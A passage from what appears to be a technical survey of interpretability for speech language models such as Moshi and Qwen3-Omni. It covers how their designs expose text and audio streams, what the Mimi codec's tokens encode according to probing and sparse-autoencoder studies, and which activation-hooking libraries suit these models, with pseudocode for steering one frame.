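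Matching codebooks didn't prove that the encoder was the same, because Alibaba could have retrained it without changing them. So Chen encoded real speech in different ways, fed the tokens to the Talker in place of its own output (teacher forcing), and measured the probability it assigned to them. The Talker assigned the highest probability to tokens from Kyutai's own software running at reduced numerical precision. Chen claims only that this setup reproduces the encoder's behaviour, since the tests would miss some changes to the encoder's weights.

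Chen rejected another test that also pointed to the public Mimi encoder. The test ranked the public encoder first even for decoders trained on tokens known to come from a slightly altered encoder, so it couldn't tell the two apart. Interpretability researchers could use this kind of check more often, because a method that gives the expected result on a real model is more convincing if it can also give a different result on a model built to differ.

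With a working encoder, a researcher can record someone whispering "Yes, it's locked", feed the tokens to the Talker and compute

log p(whispered reply | whispered question) − log p(whispered reply | ordinary question)

with the text the same in both cases. A positive value would mean that a whispered question makes a whispered reply more probable. The test needs no probe, and using the same reply twice removes much of the effect of an unfamiliar voice. The recording should be padded to a multiple of 1,920 samples, because otherwise the popular Transformers version of Mimi encodes the final frame differently from Kyutai's.

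### One sequence for text and speech

GLM-4-Voice and SpiritLM put text and speech tokens into one sequence. SpiritLM, a research model, can switch between the two mid-sentence. For the reply about the door, such a model might generate text tokens for "Yes, it's locked", then speech tokens for the same words. A separate decoder turns the speech tokens into sound. Each position holds one token, so researchers don't have to separate summed streams, and the models have no depth transformer after the backbone.

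According to Défossez and colleagues, SpiritLM's developers used the timing of words in recordings to create these switches. A training example might begin with the sound of "the back door is" and finish with the written word "locked". The developers wanted the model to represent language the same way in both forms, and they judged this by testing its common sense. Interpretability researchers could test it more directly by giving the model the same sentence as speech and as text, then checking whether a probe trained on one version works on the other.

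The logit lens is also easiest to apply to these models. Developers can add speech tokens to a text model's vocabulary, as Google did for the earlier model AudioPaLM, so that one output layer scores words and speech tokens together. Partway through a spoken "locked", a researcher can then see whether an intermediate layer favours the written word even though the model is about to output a speech token.

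The main thing hidden in these models is how the voice gets its sound. The speech tokens may identify the words but carry little information about the speaker, leaving the decoder to supply the rest. Défossez and colleagues note that SpiritLM could produce only one speaker's voice. If it answered a whisper at normal volume, the language model might have ignored the whisper, or its tokens might have been unable to represent one. Editing the speech tokens by hand and listening to the result would help show which had happened.

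Positions also stop corresponding to time, because text tokens take up positions but produce no sound. Yao and colleagues argue that putting everything in one sequence is too slow for full duplex, citing delays of up to two seconds and replies limited to about 45 seconds. They were promoting a competing design, but long sequences are a real problem because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length.

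Alibaba's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes a Talker that combines text and speech in one interleaved stream, replacing the two tracks in Qwen3-Omni. The Qwen Team made the change because mismatched rates of text and speech led to skipped words, wrong pronunciations and unclear numbers. Qwen3.5-Omni's weights are closed, so researchers can't check whether findings about Qwen3-Omni's Talker apply to the new one.

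### Text and audio in parallel

Mini-Omni generates text and audio tokens side by side. In the simplest form of this design, the model predicts all the tokens for a step from the same state:

p(w_{t+1}, a_{t+1} | h_t) = p(w_{t+1} | h_t) × Π p(a_{t+1,q} | h_t)

Moshi's equation is similar, but its right-hand side includes the new text token and the audio tokens before the current one. Changing the text token from "locked" to "open" can therefore change the sound in the same frame, whereas in a purely parallel model the change can only affect the next step, once the token has become part of the input.

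The logit lens is more convenient here than in Moshi because text and audio scores both come directly from the backbone. A researcher could compare the layer at which the written word becomes clear with the layer at which its sound does. If the word appeared first, that would suggest the model computes the content of its speech before the sound. The order wouldn't prove this, because both predictions depend on the same state and neither has to cause the other.

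A related design connects a language model to a small speech module through hidden states. MiniCPM-o 4.5 belongs to this group. So does the much smaller model in the *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026), which uses the names Thinker and Talker as well. Its Talker has four layers, and the input to them is

s_text × P_text(b_t) + s_audio × P_audio(c_t)

where b_t is a hidden state from the Thinker, c_t represents the audio tokens, each P is a learned projection, and the two s values are learned scales.

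The formula puts everything the Thinker contributes into one term. A researcher can remove that term, replace it with the term from another recording, or compare its size with that of the audio term. The voice enters separately, as a vector of 192 numbers that describes the speaker and goes into a single reserved position. Changing that vector while keeping b_t fixed would show how much of the reply's tone depends on the chosen voice. MiniMind-O is useful for developing such a test with little compute, but the results would need checking on a larger model.

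### What readable text can tell a researcher

All these models produce text as they work, so a researcher can read the words of a reply without training a probe or using the logit lens. Block says it trained Dessa without text, so that model would not offer this shortcut.

Reading the text is most informative when the text determines the speech, which depends partly on their relative timing. Défossez and colleagues showed that the same architecture can transcribe speech if the text is delayed relative to the audio, or read text aloud if the audio is delayed instead. In the second case, the text determines the words in the audio. In Moshi's normal setting, the text token comes first within each frame. Replacing "locked" with "open" in the text and listening to the reply would show how closely the speech follows the text.

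Moshi's text stream contains only the words Moshi speaks. Défossez and colleagues left out the user's words because transcribing them live would be difficult and require a separate speech recogniser. If Moshi answers "Yes, it's warm" to a question containing the word "locked", the text stream won't show whether it mistook that word for another. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Moshi to transcribe the user's speech as well, with a delay of about 480 milliseconds. The transcript makes the fine-tuned model easier to follow, but it can't show how the original Moshi processed the question.

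The text may also include things the model never says aloud. Shih and colleagues trained Moshi to reason silently in its text stream before answering, which raised its accuracy on spoken reasoning questions by a factor of 2.4 on average. In *RetroThinker*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2026) then trained it to mark and correct mistakes in this reasoning. In one example, two girls each take a sixth of 24 litres of water. The model first writes that they took 4 litres between them, then corrects this to 8. The mistake stays in the text stream, so a researcher who read only the first line would misjudge the answer.

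*Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) describes a model that mixes silent reasoning tokens with the tokens it speaks. In the paper's comparison, Qwen2.5-Omni spoke all of its reasoning aloud. When a model reasons silently, its text stream gives researchers more to read, but they have to intervene to show whether the answer depended on that reasoning. For example, they could replace a correct step with a wrong one and see whether the spoken answer changes.

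A researcher who has the weights can read the activations in all four designs. But the designs have no common place to look, so a method that works on Moshi often needs redesigning before anyone can try it on Qwen3-Omni. This supports the view that speech interpretability is short of methods as well as models. Qwen3-Omni is probably the best starting point for studying the whisper, because a researcher can control the words and the audio features separately. Moshi has an advantage for studying interruptions, because its padding tokens show when it is about to start speaking.

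| Design and models | Where to read the words | Where to look for tone | What to change | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several streams and a depth transformer (Moshi, PersonaPlex) | Text stream; text output layer applied to backbone states | Backbone state h_t; depth transformer | One stream before the addition; the text token; one direction in h_t | The user's words; which stream supplied what after the addition |
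| Thinker and Talker, sharing hidden states for text (Qwen2.5-Omni) | Thinker's text | Hidden states passed to the Talker | Hidden states for the text or for the question | Whether a text state affects the words, the tone or both |
| Thinker and Talker, sharing text tokens (Qwen3-Omni) | Thinker's text | Audio features passed to the Talker; Talker's own states | The text and the audio features, separately | Which of many past positions the Talker uses |
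| One interleaved sequence (GLM-4-Voice, SpiritLM) | Text tokens; output layer applied at speech positions | Residual stream at speech positions | Any single position | Vocal detail that the decoder adds |
| Text and audio in parallel (Mini-Omni) | Text tokens; text output scores | Shared state; audio output scores | Shared state; the text token, with an effect from the next step | Whether the word or its sound came first within a step |
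| Language model joined to a speech module (MiniMind-O, MiniCPM-o 4.5) | Language model's text | Hidden states passed between the two parts | Those hidden states; in MiniMind-O, also the speaker vector | Which parts of a hidden state the speech module uses |

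## What the tokens of neural audio codecs encode

Moshi's neural audio codec reduces every 80 milliseconds of a recording to eight tokens, and the backbone receives only these tokens from the recording. If a person whispers a question and the tokens don't encode the whispering, no probe on the backbone can detect it.

A codec has three parts. The encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, called latents, one for each frame. The quantiser replaces each latent with a few entries from fixed lists, called codebooks. A token is the position of an entry in its codebook. The decoder adds each frame's entries together and turns the resulting sequence into sound.

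### Residual vector quantisation by hand

A single list with a good match for every possible latent would be enormous. Residual vector quantisation uses several short lists instead. It picks the entry nearest to the latent, subtracts it, and repeats the process on the remainder with the next list. For a latent v, with r_0 = v, the equations in *AURA* (2026), a paper on spatial audio, amount to

c_i = the entry w in codebook i with the smallest ‖r_i − w‖²

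r_{i+1} = r_i − c_i

v̂ = c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{N−1}

Suppose the latent is (5, 3) and there are three codebooks with three entries each.

| Step | Vector to match | Codebook entries | Nearest entry | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 3) | (0, 0), (4, 4), (8, 0) | (4, 4), the second | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (1, 1), (−1, 0), (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5), the third | (0, −0.5) |
| 3 | (0, −0.5) | (0, −0.4), (0.3, 0), (−0.2, 0.2) | (0, −0.4), the first | (0, −0.1) |

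The codec stores the tokens 2, 3, 1. The decoder looks them up and adds (4, 4), (1, −0.5) and (0, −0.4) to get (5, 3.1). Nine entries can represent 27 different vectors this way. The decoder cannot recover the remaining error of 0.1, because the codec did not store it.

Later tokens are hard to interpret because each one only corrects the result of the earlier ones. The third entry in the second codebook moves the result a little to the right and down from wherever the first codebook put it, so it might adjust a vowel in one frame and a burst of noise in another. The sounds in which a late token occurs may therefore have little in common.

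### How Mimi makes its tokens

Mimi, Moshi's codec, shortens the signal in stages by factors of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 2, or 1,920 in total. This reduces 24,000 samples a second to 12.5 frames a second. Each frame becomes a latent of 512 numbers, which Mimi projects down to 256 before quantising. The encoder also contains a transformer that draws on earlier frames, so in "the back door is locked", the tokens for "locked" depend partly on the sound of "back door".

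Mimi's quantiser has two branches. Défossez and colleagues trained the first, a single codebook, to imitate WavLM, a speech model that learned by predicting hidden parts of recordings. In this process, called distillation, they averaged WavLM's vectors down to Mimi's frame rate and penalised the cosine distance between these averages and the codebook's output. WavLM can't run live because it uses later audio as well as earlier audio, but Mimi needed it only during training.

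The second branch is a chain of seven residual codebooks. Most of the studies below label the distilled codebook 0 and the residual codebooks 1 to 7.

Défossez and colleagues also tried a single chain of eight codebooks with the distilled one first. This reduced the sound quality, probably because the other seven could only correct what the first left over. In the split design, codebook 1 starts again from the whole latent, so it holds a rough copy of the sound by itself. The decoder receives c_0 + (c_1 + … + c_7).

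Each codebook has 2,048 entries, and 2,048 is 2¹¹, so a token takes 11 bits. Mimi's bitrate is therefore

8 tokens × 11 bits × 12.5 frames a second = 1,100 bits a second, or 1.1 kbps

An uncompressed 16-bit recording at the same sampling rate takes 384 kbps, about 350 times as much.

### Is the "semantic" codebook semantic?

Défossez and colleagues call the tokens from codebook 0 "semantic" and the rest "acoustic". They use "semantic" to mean that the tokens correlate strongly with linguistic content, which is a weaker claim than saying they represent meaning.

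In *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the vectors of Mimi and three other codecs represent the meaning of words or their sound. They cut single words out of audiobook recordings and measured the distances between the vectors for pairs of words. "Big" should be close to "large" if the vectors represent meaning, and "accept" close to "except" if they represent sound. In all four codecs, the distances reflected sound much more than meaning. Using MRI recordings of people talking, they also found that distillation from WavLM had made Mimi's first codebook track the shape of the vocal tract.

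Shi and colleagues then compared Mimi's vectors for spoken words with the accompanying language model's initial vectors for the same written words. The similarity was 0.329 out of 1, only 0.087 higher than for randomly paired words.

The study points to a misleading name more than a defect in the codec. Text models learn that "big" and "large" are synonyms even though the spellings are unrelated, and a speech model can presumably learn meaning from tokens that don't encode it. Researchers looking for meaning in Moshi should therefore look in the backbone rather than in the codebook called "semantic".

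### Phonemes in codebook 0

Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, asked whether the tokens in codebook 0 correspond to phonemes. They used two sentences that every speaker in the TIMIT corpus reads aloud, and kept only recordings of the most common length, which left 58 speakers for one sentence and 55 for the other. They labelled each token with the phoneme that filled most of its 80 milliseconds. Their score was

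PNMI = I(token; phoneme) / H(phoneme)

which is the share of the uncertainty about the phoneme that disappears once the token is known. Codebook 0 scored 0.84 on both sentences. Shuffled tokens scored 0.22 and 0.29.

On average, a token's most common phoneme accounted for about 89% of its uses. Each phoneme, however, was spread over the equivalent of about six equally common tokens.

Few of these associations carried over from one sentence to the other. For 14 of the 15 phonemes that occurred in both sentences, the tokens differed between them by more than chance would explain, and for /g/ and /s/ they barely overlapped. The score of 0.84 therefore applies only within one sentence, and a dictionary of tokens built from the first sentence would mostly fail on the second. Saloev and colleagues think that the tokens represent allophones, the variants of a phoneme that depend on its neighbours.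 That seems likely, but two sentences aren't enough to separate the effect of neighbouring sounds from the effect of everything else Mimi's transformer uses.

The other seven codebooks scored between 0.56 and 0.67, which suggests that they also carry phonetic information. These scores are less certain than the one for codebook 0, because Saloev and colleagues report a score on shuffled tokens only for that codebook. Shuffling measures how much of a score is due to the small sample. The longer sentence provides only 2,436 tokens per codebook (58 speakers × 42 frames), and each codebook has 2,048 entries. An entry that occurs only once predicts its phoneme perfectly, even if it carries no phonetic information.

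The effect is probably larger in later codebooks, because they use more of their entries. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (Ballier, Saloev et al., 2026) reports that encoding variants of a single sentence produced 27 different tokens in codebook 0 and 823 in codebook 7.

Even so, the conclusion may well be right. In *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025) matched Mimi's tokens to units from HuBERT, another speech model, and found considerable linguistic content in the later codebooks. Shi and colleagues found that codebooks 1 to 7 tracked the vocal tract even without codebook 0.

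Two experiments that overwrote codebook 0 are harder to reconcile. Ballier and colleagues filled it with arbitrary numbers and thought the result sounded very similar to the original. Saloev and colleagues, three of the same researchers, replaced all its tokens with one constant value, which raised a speech recogniser's word error rate from 49% to 70%.

The second experiment used only eight sentences from one speaker, and passing them through Mimi raised the error rate from 19% to 49% even with no tokens changed. The different measures may explain the disagreement, since a listener who knows the sentence can fill in sounds that a recogniser misses. Both results suggest that the words partly survive without codebook 0.

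### Intonation, pitch and voice

English speakers often use the melody at the end of a phrase to show whether they are asking or telling. In *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes*, Vigneaux and Cole (2026) looked for eight of these melodies, called nuclear tunes, in Mimi. They used 4,656 recordings of short sentences such as "They honored Melanie". Thirty people produced 4,608 of these by imitating the tunes in the other 48, which were resynthesised.

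Vigneaux and Cole took a weighted average of Mimi's vectors over the final word of each recording, reduced the averages to fewer dimensions and trained a linear classifier on them. They did this for the latents before quantisation and for individual codebooks.

| Task | Best average accuracy | Approximate score from always guessing the commonest class |
|---|---|---|
| All eight tunes | 31% | 13% |
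| Five groups that people reliably tell apart | 45% | 25% |
| Rising against falling tunes (two versions of the task) | 74–89% | 50% |

Codebook 1 beat codebook 0 on every task. This fits poorly with codebook 0's "semantic" label, because these tunes carry meaning and don't depend on who is speaking. But the result is unsurprising given the split quantiser, in which codebook 1 approximates the whole sound while codebook 0 imitates WavLM. Vigneaux and Cole point out that the benchmark used to evaluate WavLM hardly tested prosody.

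They suspect that codecs have a fundamental limit here, because even nonlinear probes did much worse than people on the five groups. The probing method may explain part of that gap, since averaging over a word blurs the order in which the pitch moved, and a tune depends on that order.

Ballier and colleagues varied the last syllable of "He arrived on time" across 1,029 versions, changing its pitch in steps of 10 Hz and its duration in steps of 10 milliseconds. Their classifier predicted each version's values from the five other versions with the most similar tokens. It got the duration right 92.3% of the time, the pitch 15.5%, and the glissando (how the pitch glides) 8.1%. They note that the duration score may be trivial, since a longer syllable fills more frames.

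The pitch score looks very poor, but it covers about 40 possible values, and a guess that was 10 Hz out counted as wrong. The method also treated two tokens with almost identical vectors as completely different. So the two studies disagree less than their scores suggest. Mimi preserves broad differences in pitch, but neither study shows how much fine detail it loses.

This kind of negative result can be misleading. When Sadok and colleagues plotted the tokens of SpeechTokenizer, another speech codec, they saw almost no ordering by pitch, but a network they trained on the same tokens estimated pitch well.

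Whispering is closer to what Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, call voice quality, for which their labels include "hushed" and "soft". They rebuilt speech from only the first k of a codec's K codebooks and checked whether automatic classifiers gave the same verdict as on the original. A trait's depth is

(k − 1) / (K − 1), for the smallest k at which agreement reaches 90% of its value with all K codebooks

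On average across 17 codecs, the speaker's sex required the least codebook depth, and voice quality and age required the most. Laughter required about 20% of the depth, and coughs and sneezes required 50 to 60%. How well the usual coarse-to-fine description of codebooks fits therefore depends on the trait.

Lee and colleagues tested Mimi with 32 codebooks, but Moshi uses only the first eight, which reach a depth of 7/31, or 23%. If Mimi needs more than eight codebooks to encode a whisper, Moshi receives a degraded version of it. The average over 17 codecs doesn't show whether this happens in Mimi. The classifiers may also have reacted to the poor sound of speech rebuilt from a few codebooks.

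### Sparse autoencoders on codecs

Probes look for properties that a researcher has chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds its features without labels.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied SAEs to accent in four codecs. EnCodec and DAC learned only to reproduce sound, while SpeechTokenizer and Mimi also imitate a speech model in one codebook. The team averaged each recording's quantised vectors into one vector u, then trained an SAE that keeps only the k largest features:

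z = TopK(W(u − b), k)

They trained one classifier to tell American from British accents using u, and another using z. If the score (macro-F1, in %) was only slightly lower with z, a few features were enough to represent the accent, and they counted the codec as more interpretable. The table shows the scores with their smallest dictionary and sparsest setting. The last column comes from their later steering study.

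| Codec | Speech model it imitates | Score from u | Score from z | Steering male voices towards female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec (6 kbps) | None | 80.2 | 63.0 | Weaker |
| DAC | None | 79.7 | 74.2 | Weaker |
| SpeechTokenizer | HuBERT | 92.4 | 87.9 | Strong |
| Mimi | WavLM | 88.8 | 82.4 | Strong |

DAC had the smallest drop in 13 of 16 settings. SpeechTokenizer had the smallest in 14 of 16 on a harder task, telling American accents from those of speakers from outside North America and the British Isles. But ranking codecs by the drop favors those that start with low scores. In the table, accent can be identified more accurately from Mimi's few active features than from DAC's complete vectors. The team also tested only whether a small number of features retained accent information, not whether a person could interpret any single feature.

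The codecs represent accent differently. Mimi lost 6.4 points with the full z, 8.1 with only the identities of the active features, and 38.9 with only their strengths. DAC showed the opposite pattern, losing 9.8 points with the identities alone and 5.0 with the strengths alone. It therefore makes sense to look in Mimi for features that switch on for a particular accent.

In a second paper with the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed the values of SAE features and decoded the result into speech. This time they trained the SAE on single frames. For Mimi, it had 5,120 features, with 52 active at once. They found the 30 features most associated with each sex. To make a woman's voice sound male, they set the female features to −α and the male ones to +α in frames where those features were already active.

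Changing selected features brought an automatic classifier's estimated probability that the speaker was female close to zero in all five codecs tested, including one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Deleting those features (α = 0) was enough to produce much of the effect. In Mimi, changing 30 random features had little effect on the estimate.

Steering was less consistent for other traits. It made older voices sound younger in every codec, but it made younger voices sound older only inconsistently, and the classifier never rated EnCodec's voices as older than it had before steering. American accents shifted more readily towards British than towards South Asian ones. Raising α sometimes weakened an effect.

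Steering also generally increased word errors and reduced predicted sound quality, so the chosen features encoded more than the intended trait. Mimi and SpeechTokenizer degraded relatively little. The team selected the features using the same recordings they steered. They justify this by saying that anyone steering would have labelled recordings, but the results don't show whether the features would work on new speakers.

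In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Paek, Zang and colleagues instead linked features to acoustic properties. Using about 31 hours of audio, mostly music and singing, they trained SAEs on the latents of EnCodec, WavTokenizer (another codec) and the autoencoder behind DiffRhythm, a music generator. Linear classifiers then predicted pitch, loudness and timbre from the features.

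Pitch was the easiest to classify, with 75 to 87% accuracy across 66 values. Loudness and timbre had 20 values each. Accuracy for loudness was 56 to 63% in EnCodec but only 17 to 49% in the other two codecs, and accuracy for timbre was 17 to 46%. Because the classifiers are linear, their weights can serve as steering directions. In an example with a chord, adding the direction for a higher pitch left loudness and timbre mostly unchanged.

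A whisper differs from ordinary speech largely in loudness and timbre, the two properties that were harder to read. These numbers aren't reliable for speech, given the training data, but the method would transfer easily. A researcher could train the same classifiers on matched whispered and ordinary recordings encoded with Mimi.

### Interpreting a model that works from tokens

Everything Moshi learns about the user's voice passes through Mimi's tokens. For any activation h in the backbone that depends on the recording, this gives

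I(whisper; h) ≤ I(whisper; tokens) ≤ I(whisper; recording)

Later layers can make information easier to read, but they can't recover what the codec has discarded. If a probe fails to find whispering in Moshi, its codec, Mimi, may have discarded that information, in which case a larger backbone wouldn't help.

A researcher can check this before running Moshi by encoding the whispered question with eight codebooks and then decoding it. If the copy still sounds whispered, the tokens contain the whisper. If it doesn't, the decoder may have failed to use information in the tokens, so a probe on them is also worth trying. The copy needs to be compared with the original, because it can sound natural and still be inaccurate. Défossez and colleagues found that Mimi sounded much better when they trained it only to produce convincing speech, without directly penalizing differences from the recording,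 even though objective measures of accuracy got much worse.

In Qwen3-Omni, the limits of codec tokens affect only the reply, because the Thinker receives the question as continuous vectors and only the Talker's answer consists of codec tokens. The model could therefore represent a whispered question clearly and still answer at normal volume because the tokens represent whispering badly. Qwen3-Omni uses 16 codebooks, so its tokens may have more capacity to encode whispering than Moshi's.

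Tokens also don't correspond to units of language such as words or phonemes. If the word "locked" lasts 0.4 seconds, it takes up five frames and 40 tokens. In the sentences that Saloev and colleagues used, phonemes lasted 74 to 82 milliseconds on average, close to the length of a frame, but their lengths varied so much that their boundaries rarely lined up with those of the frames. Ballier and colleagues divided 52,749 frames into four slices each, and a phoneme classifier gave all four slices the same label in only 64% of the frames.

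A finding about one phoneme in Moshi may therefore depend on where the frame boundaries fall. Adding 40 milliseconds of silence to the start of the recording shifts every boundary by half a frame relative to the speech, so repeating the analysis on the shifted copy is an easy way to check. Edits should also cover more than one token. Saloev and colleagues replaced the codebook 0 token in a single frame and saw no rise in word errors, presumably because the other codebooks and the neighbouring frames supplied the missing information.

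Models built on the same codec share its limits. *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026) describes a Hindi version of Moshi whose developers replaced the text vocabulary but kept the codec, Mimi, frozen because it reproduced Hindi adequately. Mimi was trained mostly on English, and Hindi distinguishes some consonants that English speakers treat as the same. If Mimi's tokens don't clearly preserve those distinctions, the Hindi model has to infer the word from context, and researchers studying its backbone could mistake this for a failure to understand Hindi.

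Codecs are a useful test of what limits the field, because their weights are public and the models are small. The nine probing and SAE studies covered here all appeared in 2025 and 2026, so work followed once the materials were available. But six of them came from two groups, one at the University of Southern California and one at Université Paris Cité. None of the nine traced a trait from Mimi's tokens through Moshi's backbone, although both models are free to download. This suggests the field is short of researchers more than models.

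## Software for reading and changing activations in multi-stream audio models

To trace a whisper from Mimi's tokens into Moshi's backbone, researchers need software that can read and change activations while Moshi runs. PyTorch, the library most researchers use to run neural networks, can do this with its built-in hooks. A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a module (a named part of the network), and PyTorch calls it each time that module finishes computing. Most interpretability libraries are built on these hooks, as Poupart (2025) notes in *TDHook*. The libraries let researchers write less code, and they add shared names and tests.

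### Shared names or any model

Developers name the parts of their models differently, so code written for one model can fail on another. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2, whose layers are at `transformer.h`, and Llama, whose layers are at `model.layers`.

TransformerLens, a popular library for studying text models, hides these differences behind one set of names. It used to reimplement every model, which took a long time and could introduce errors. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a new version that instead wraps the original code from Hugging Face's Transformers library. Each architecture needs an adapter that maps its module names to the shared ones, so the input to the first layer is `blocks.0.hook_in` in every model. Version 3.0 came out in April 2026 with adapters for 48 architectures.

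nnsight accepts any PyTorch model and leaves its names alone. The researcher writes ordinary code inside a tracing block, as if the activations already existed, and nnsight runs each line when the model reaches that point. The same code can run on NDIF, a service that hosts models too large for the researcher's own machine.

nnterp puts standard names on top of nnsight and tests each model as it loads. For example, it checks that activations have the expected shape and that changing them changes the output. Dumas reports that these tests caught a problem with version 4.54 of Transformers on the day it came out. Llama and Qwen layers had started returning a bare array of activations instead of a tuple containing one. Code that used `output[0]` to unpack the tuple would now select the first recording in the batch, often without an error message.

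TDHook also works with any PyTorch model. Poupart designed it for models with several inputs and outputs, so it seems promising for speech. It includes more than 25 ready-made methods. Poupart counts none in nnsight, but he chose the features in that comparison to show TDHook's strengths.

vLLM-Lens is for large experiments. It adds probes and steering to vLLM, an engine that runs language models quickly. On a text model with 30 billion parameters, its developers found it about eight times faster than plain Transformers at collecting activations from one layer. It only reads and changes the residual stream, so other parts of the model need extra code.

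### What each tool supports for audio

| Tool | Models it accepts | Support for audio | Speech generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | Any PyTorch model | Nothing specific | Usable with the researcher's own code |
| TransformerLens | Models with an adapter | HuBERT, Qwen2-Audio, GLM-ASR, Audio Flamingo 3, Music Flamingo | Apparently no adapter |
| nnsight | Any PyTorch model | Nothing specific | Usable as generic PyTorch models |
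| nnterp | Models with one stack of layers and one output layer | No speech model among those tested | Poor fit without changes |
| TDHook | Any PyTorch model | Nothing specific | Usable as generic PyTorch models |
| vLLM-Lens | Models that vLLM runs | Nothing specific | Depends on vLLM's support |

In late May 2026, HuBERT was the only speech model on TransformerLens's list of adapters (*transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*). HuBERT is an encoder, so it turns audio into vectors and can't generate speech. Over the summer, TransformerLens's developers added the other four models in the table, which all take in audio and output text. The library still appears to have no adapter for Whisper, Qwen-Omni or Moshi.

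Support for these models is also more limited than the list suggests. The standard tests check each part of a wrapped model against the original, but they skip Qwen2-Audio's audio encoder because they use inputs shaped like text and the encoder expects 3,000 spectrogram frames. TransformerLens's developers report that the wrapped Qwen2-Audio matches the original exactly on text. Anyone using it to study tone of voice should repeat that comparison with a recording.

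nnsight comes with wrappers for Transformers, for vLLM and for diffusers (a library mostly of image generators), but not for audio. A researcher can still load Moshi as a generic PyTorch model. The documentation demonstrates NDIF with Llama 3.1 8B and mentions no hosted speech model, so it would be unwise to plan a study around NDIF without checking its current list.

Fast inference engines are adding support for audio models, but mainly for those that take turns. vLLM-Omni extends vLLM to models such as Qwen3-Omni. In February 2026, a contributor offered to add PersonaPlex in vLLM-Omni's *[New Model]: Add PersonaPlex (nvidia/personaplex-7b-v1) MVP support* (2026). The main difficulty was that PersonaPlex is full duplex, while vLLM-Omni mostly works in turns, so the contributor planned to start with a turn-based version and leave overlapping speech for later. That version would help researchers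 study PersonaPlex's voice or role, but not why it interrupts less than Moshi.

### What breaks in a speech generator

Tools for text models generally assume one token per position. The main class in TransformerLens, documented in *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, has one table of token embeddings and one unembedding matrix. Moshi has 17 tokens at each frame and separate output layers for text and audio. A tool that returns only one unembedding matrix for Moshi would most sensibly return the text one, which leaves out everything about how the reply sounds.

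Moshi also generates in a nested loop, running the depth transformer eight times for each backbone step. In two seconds of conversation, a hook on a backbone layer would run 25 times and a hook on a depth layer 200 times. The depth hook receives no frame or audio token label, but the researcher can work out both from the call number. With all counts starting at 0, call n belongs to frame ⌊n/8⌋ and audio token n mod 8. nnsight can step through generation, but its documented loop has a single index, so the researcher would probably need the same conversion.

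Live conversation also changes the shape of the activations. In a text experiment, a researcher often runs the whole prompt at once and gets an array with one row per position. A streaming model receives only the newest frame at each step and keeps what it needs from earlier frames in a cache, so the hook gets an array with a single row, and row 0 always holds the current frame. After a model generates text, TransformerLens can return the activations by running the finished sequence through the model again, but according to its documentation, this doesn't work for multimodal models.

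Qwen3-Omni causes a different problem because it has two transformers, the Thinker and the Talker, that both generate tokens. nnterp is built for models with one set of embeddings, one stack of layers and one output layer. TransformerLens has adapters for encoder–decoder models, which have two stacks, but in those models the encoder finishes before the decoder starts. Qwen3-Omni's Talker can start generating speech while the Thinker is still generating text, so a tool would have to record the order of their steps to show which of the Thinker's tokens the Talker had already received. Loading only the Thinker would avoid this, but the model would then produce no speech to study.

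Some speech models also run on code outside the Transformers library. Moshi, for example, has one version in Transformers and another in Kyutai's own software. According to Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, the new TransformerLens is meant to load any PyTorch model, on Hugging Face or not, after the user configures one file. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains that the normal loading function still starts by reading the architecture's name from Hugging Face's configuration file. A researcher can bypass that function by supplying a model and an adapter directly, but then has to write the adapter. nnsight and plain hooks work much the same wherever the model's code comes from.

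The tools also lack a shared definition of "position" in a speech model. TransformerLens has a function that finds a token's position in a string, but it can't find the user's word "locked" in a conversation with Moshi, because Moshi's text stream contains only Moshi's own words. Suppose the word starts 1.10 seconds into the recording. In Moshi, that is frame 13, or calls 104 to 111 of a depth layer. In Qwen3-Omni's Thinker, it is position 13 plus the number of tokens that come before the audio. In GLM-4-Voice, some positions hold text and take up no time. Researchers could compare results more easily if they reported the time in seconds along with the module, the stream and, where relevant, the codebook.

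### Changing one frame of a conversation with Moshi

The pseudocode below saves the output of one backbone layer while Moshi listens to "Is the back door locked?", finds the frames for "locked", and changes one of them. It uses plain PyTorch hooks. Its module and function names are placeholders because the real names differ between versions of Moshi.

```
LAYER, EDIT_FRAME, BETA = 20, 18, 4.0
saved, reply, frame = [], [], 0

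def hook(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0] if output is a tuple, else output   # 1 × 1 × 4,096
    saved.append(copy of h)
    if frame == EDIT_FRAME:
        h = h + BETA * whisper_direction
    return h in the same form as output

handle = backbone.layers[LAYER].register_forward_hook(hook)
for frame, chunk in enumerate(user_audio in chunks of 1,920 samples):
    user_tokens = mimi.encode(chunk)        # streaming, 8 tokens
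    own_tokens = moshi.step(user_tokens)    # continues the dialogue
    reply.append(mimi.decode(own_tokens))
handle.remove()

first = floor(1.10 / 0.08)                  # frame 13
last = floor(1.50 / 0.08)                   # frame 18
locked = saved[first to last + 1]           # frames 13 to 19
```

The times 1.10 and 1.50 mark the start and end of the word. A forced aligner, a program that matches a known transcript to a recording, can supply them. The saved section includes one extra frame because Moshi delays seven of the eight audio tokens by a frame. `whisper_direction` is a steering vector for whispering, computed at this layer.

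Some versions of the software may add a step at the start, so the researcher should check the alignment before trusting it. One way is to run Moshi twice with its own tokens fixed, once on silence and once on the same silence with a loud click at 1.10 seconds. The saved activations should first differ at frame 13. If they first differ at frame 14, every frame number needs shifting by one.

Checking that `saved` has one entry per frame also shows whether the hook ran every time. Fast software sometimes records a sequence of GPU operations once and then replays it, and Python hooks don't run during the replay. The model would still talk normally, but the activations would be missing and the edit would do nothing.

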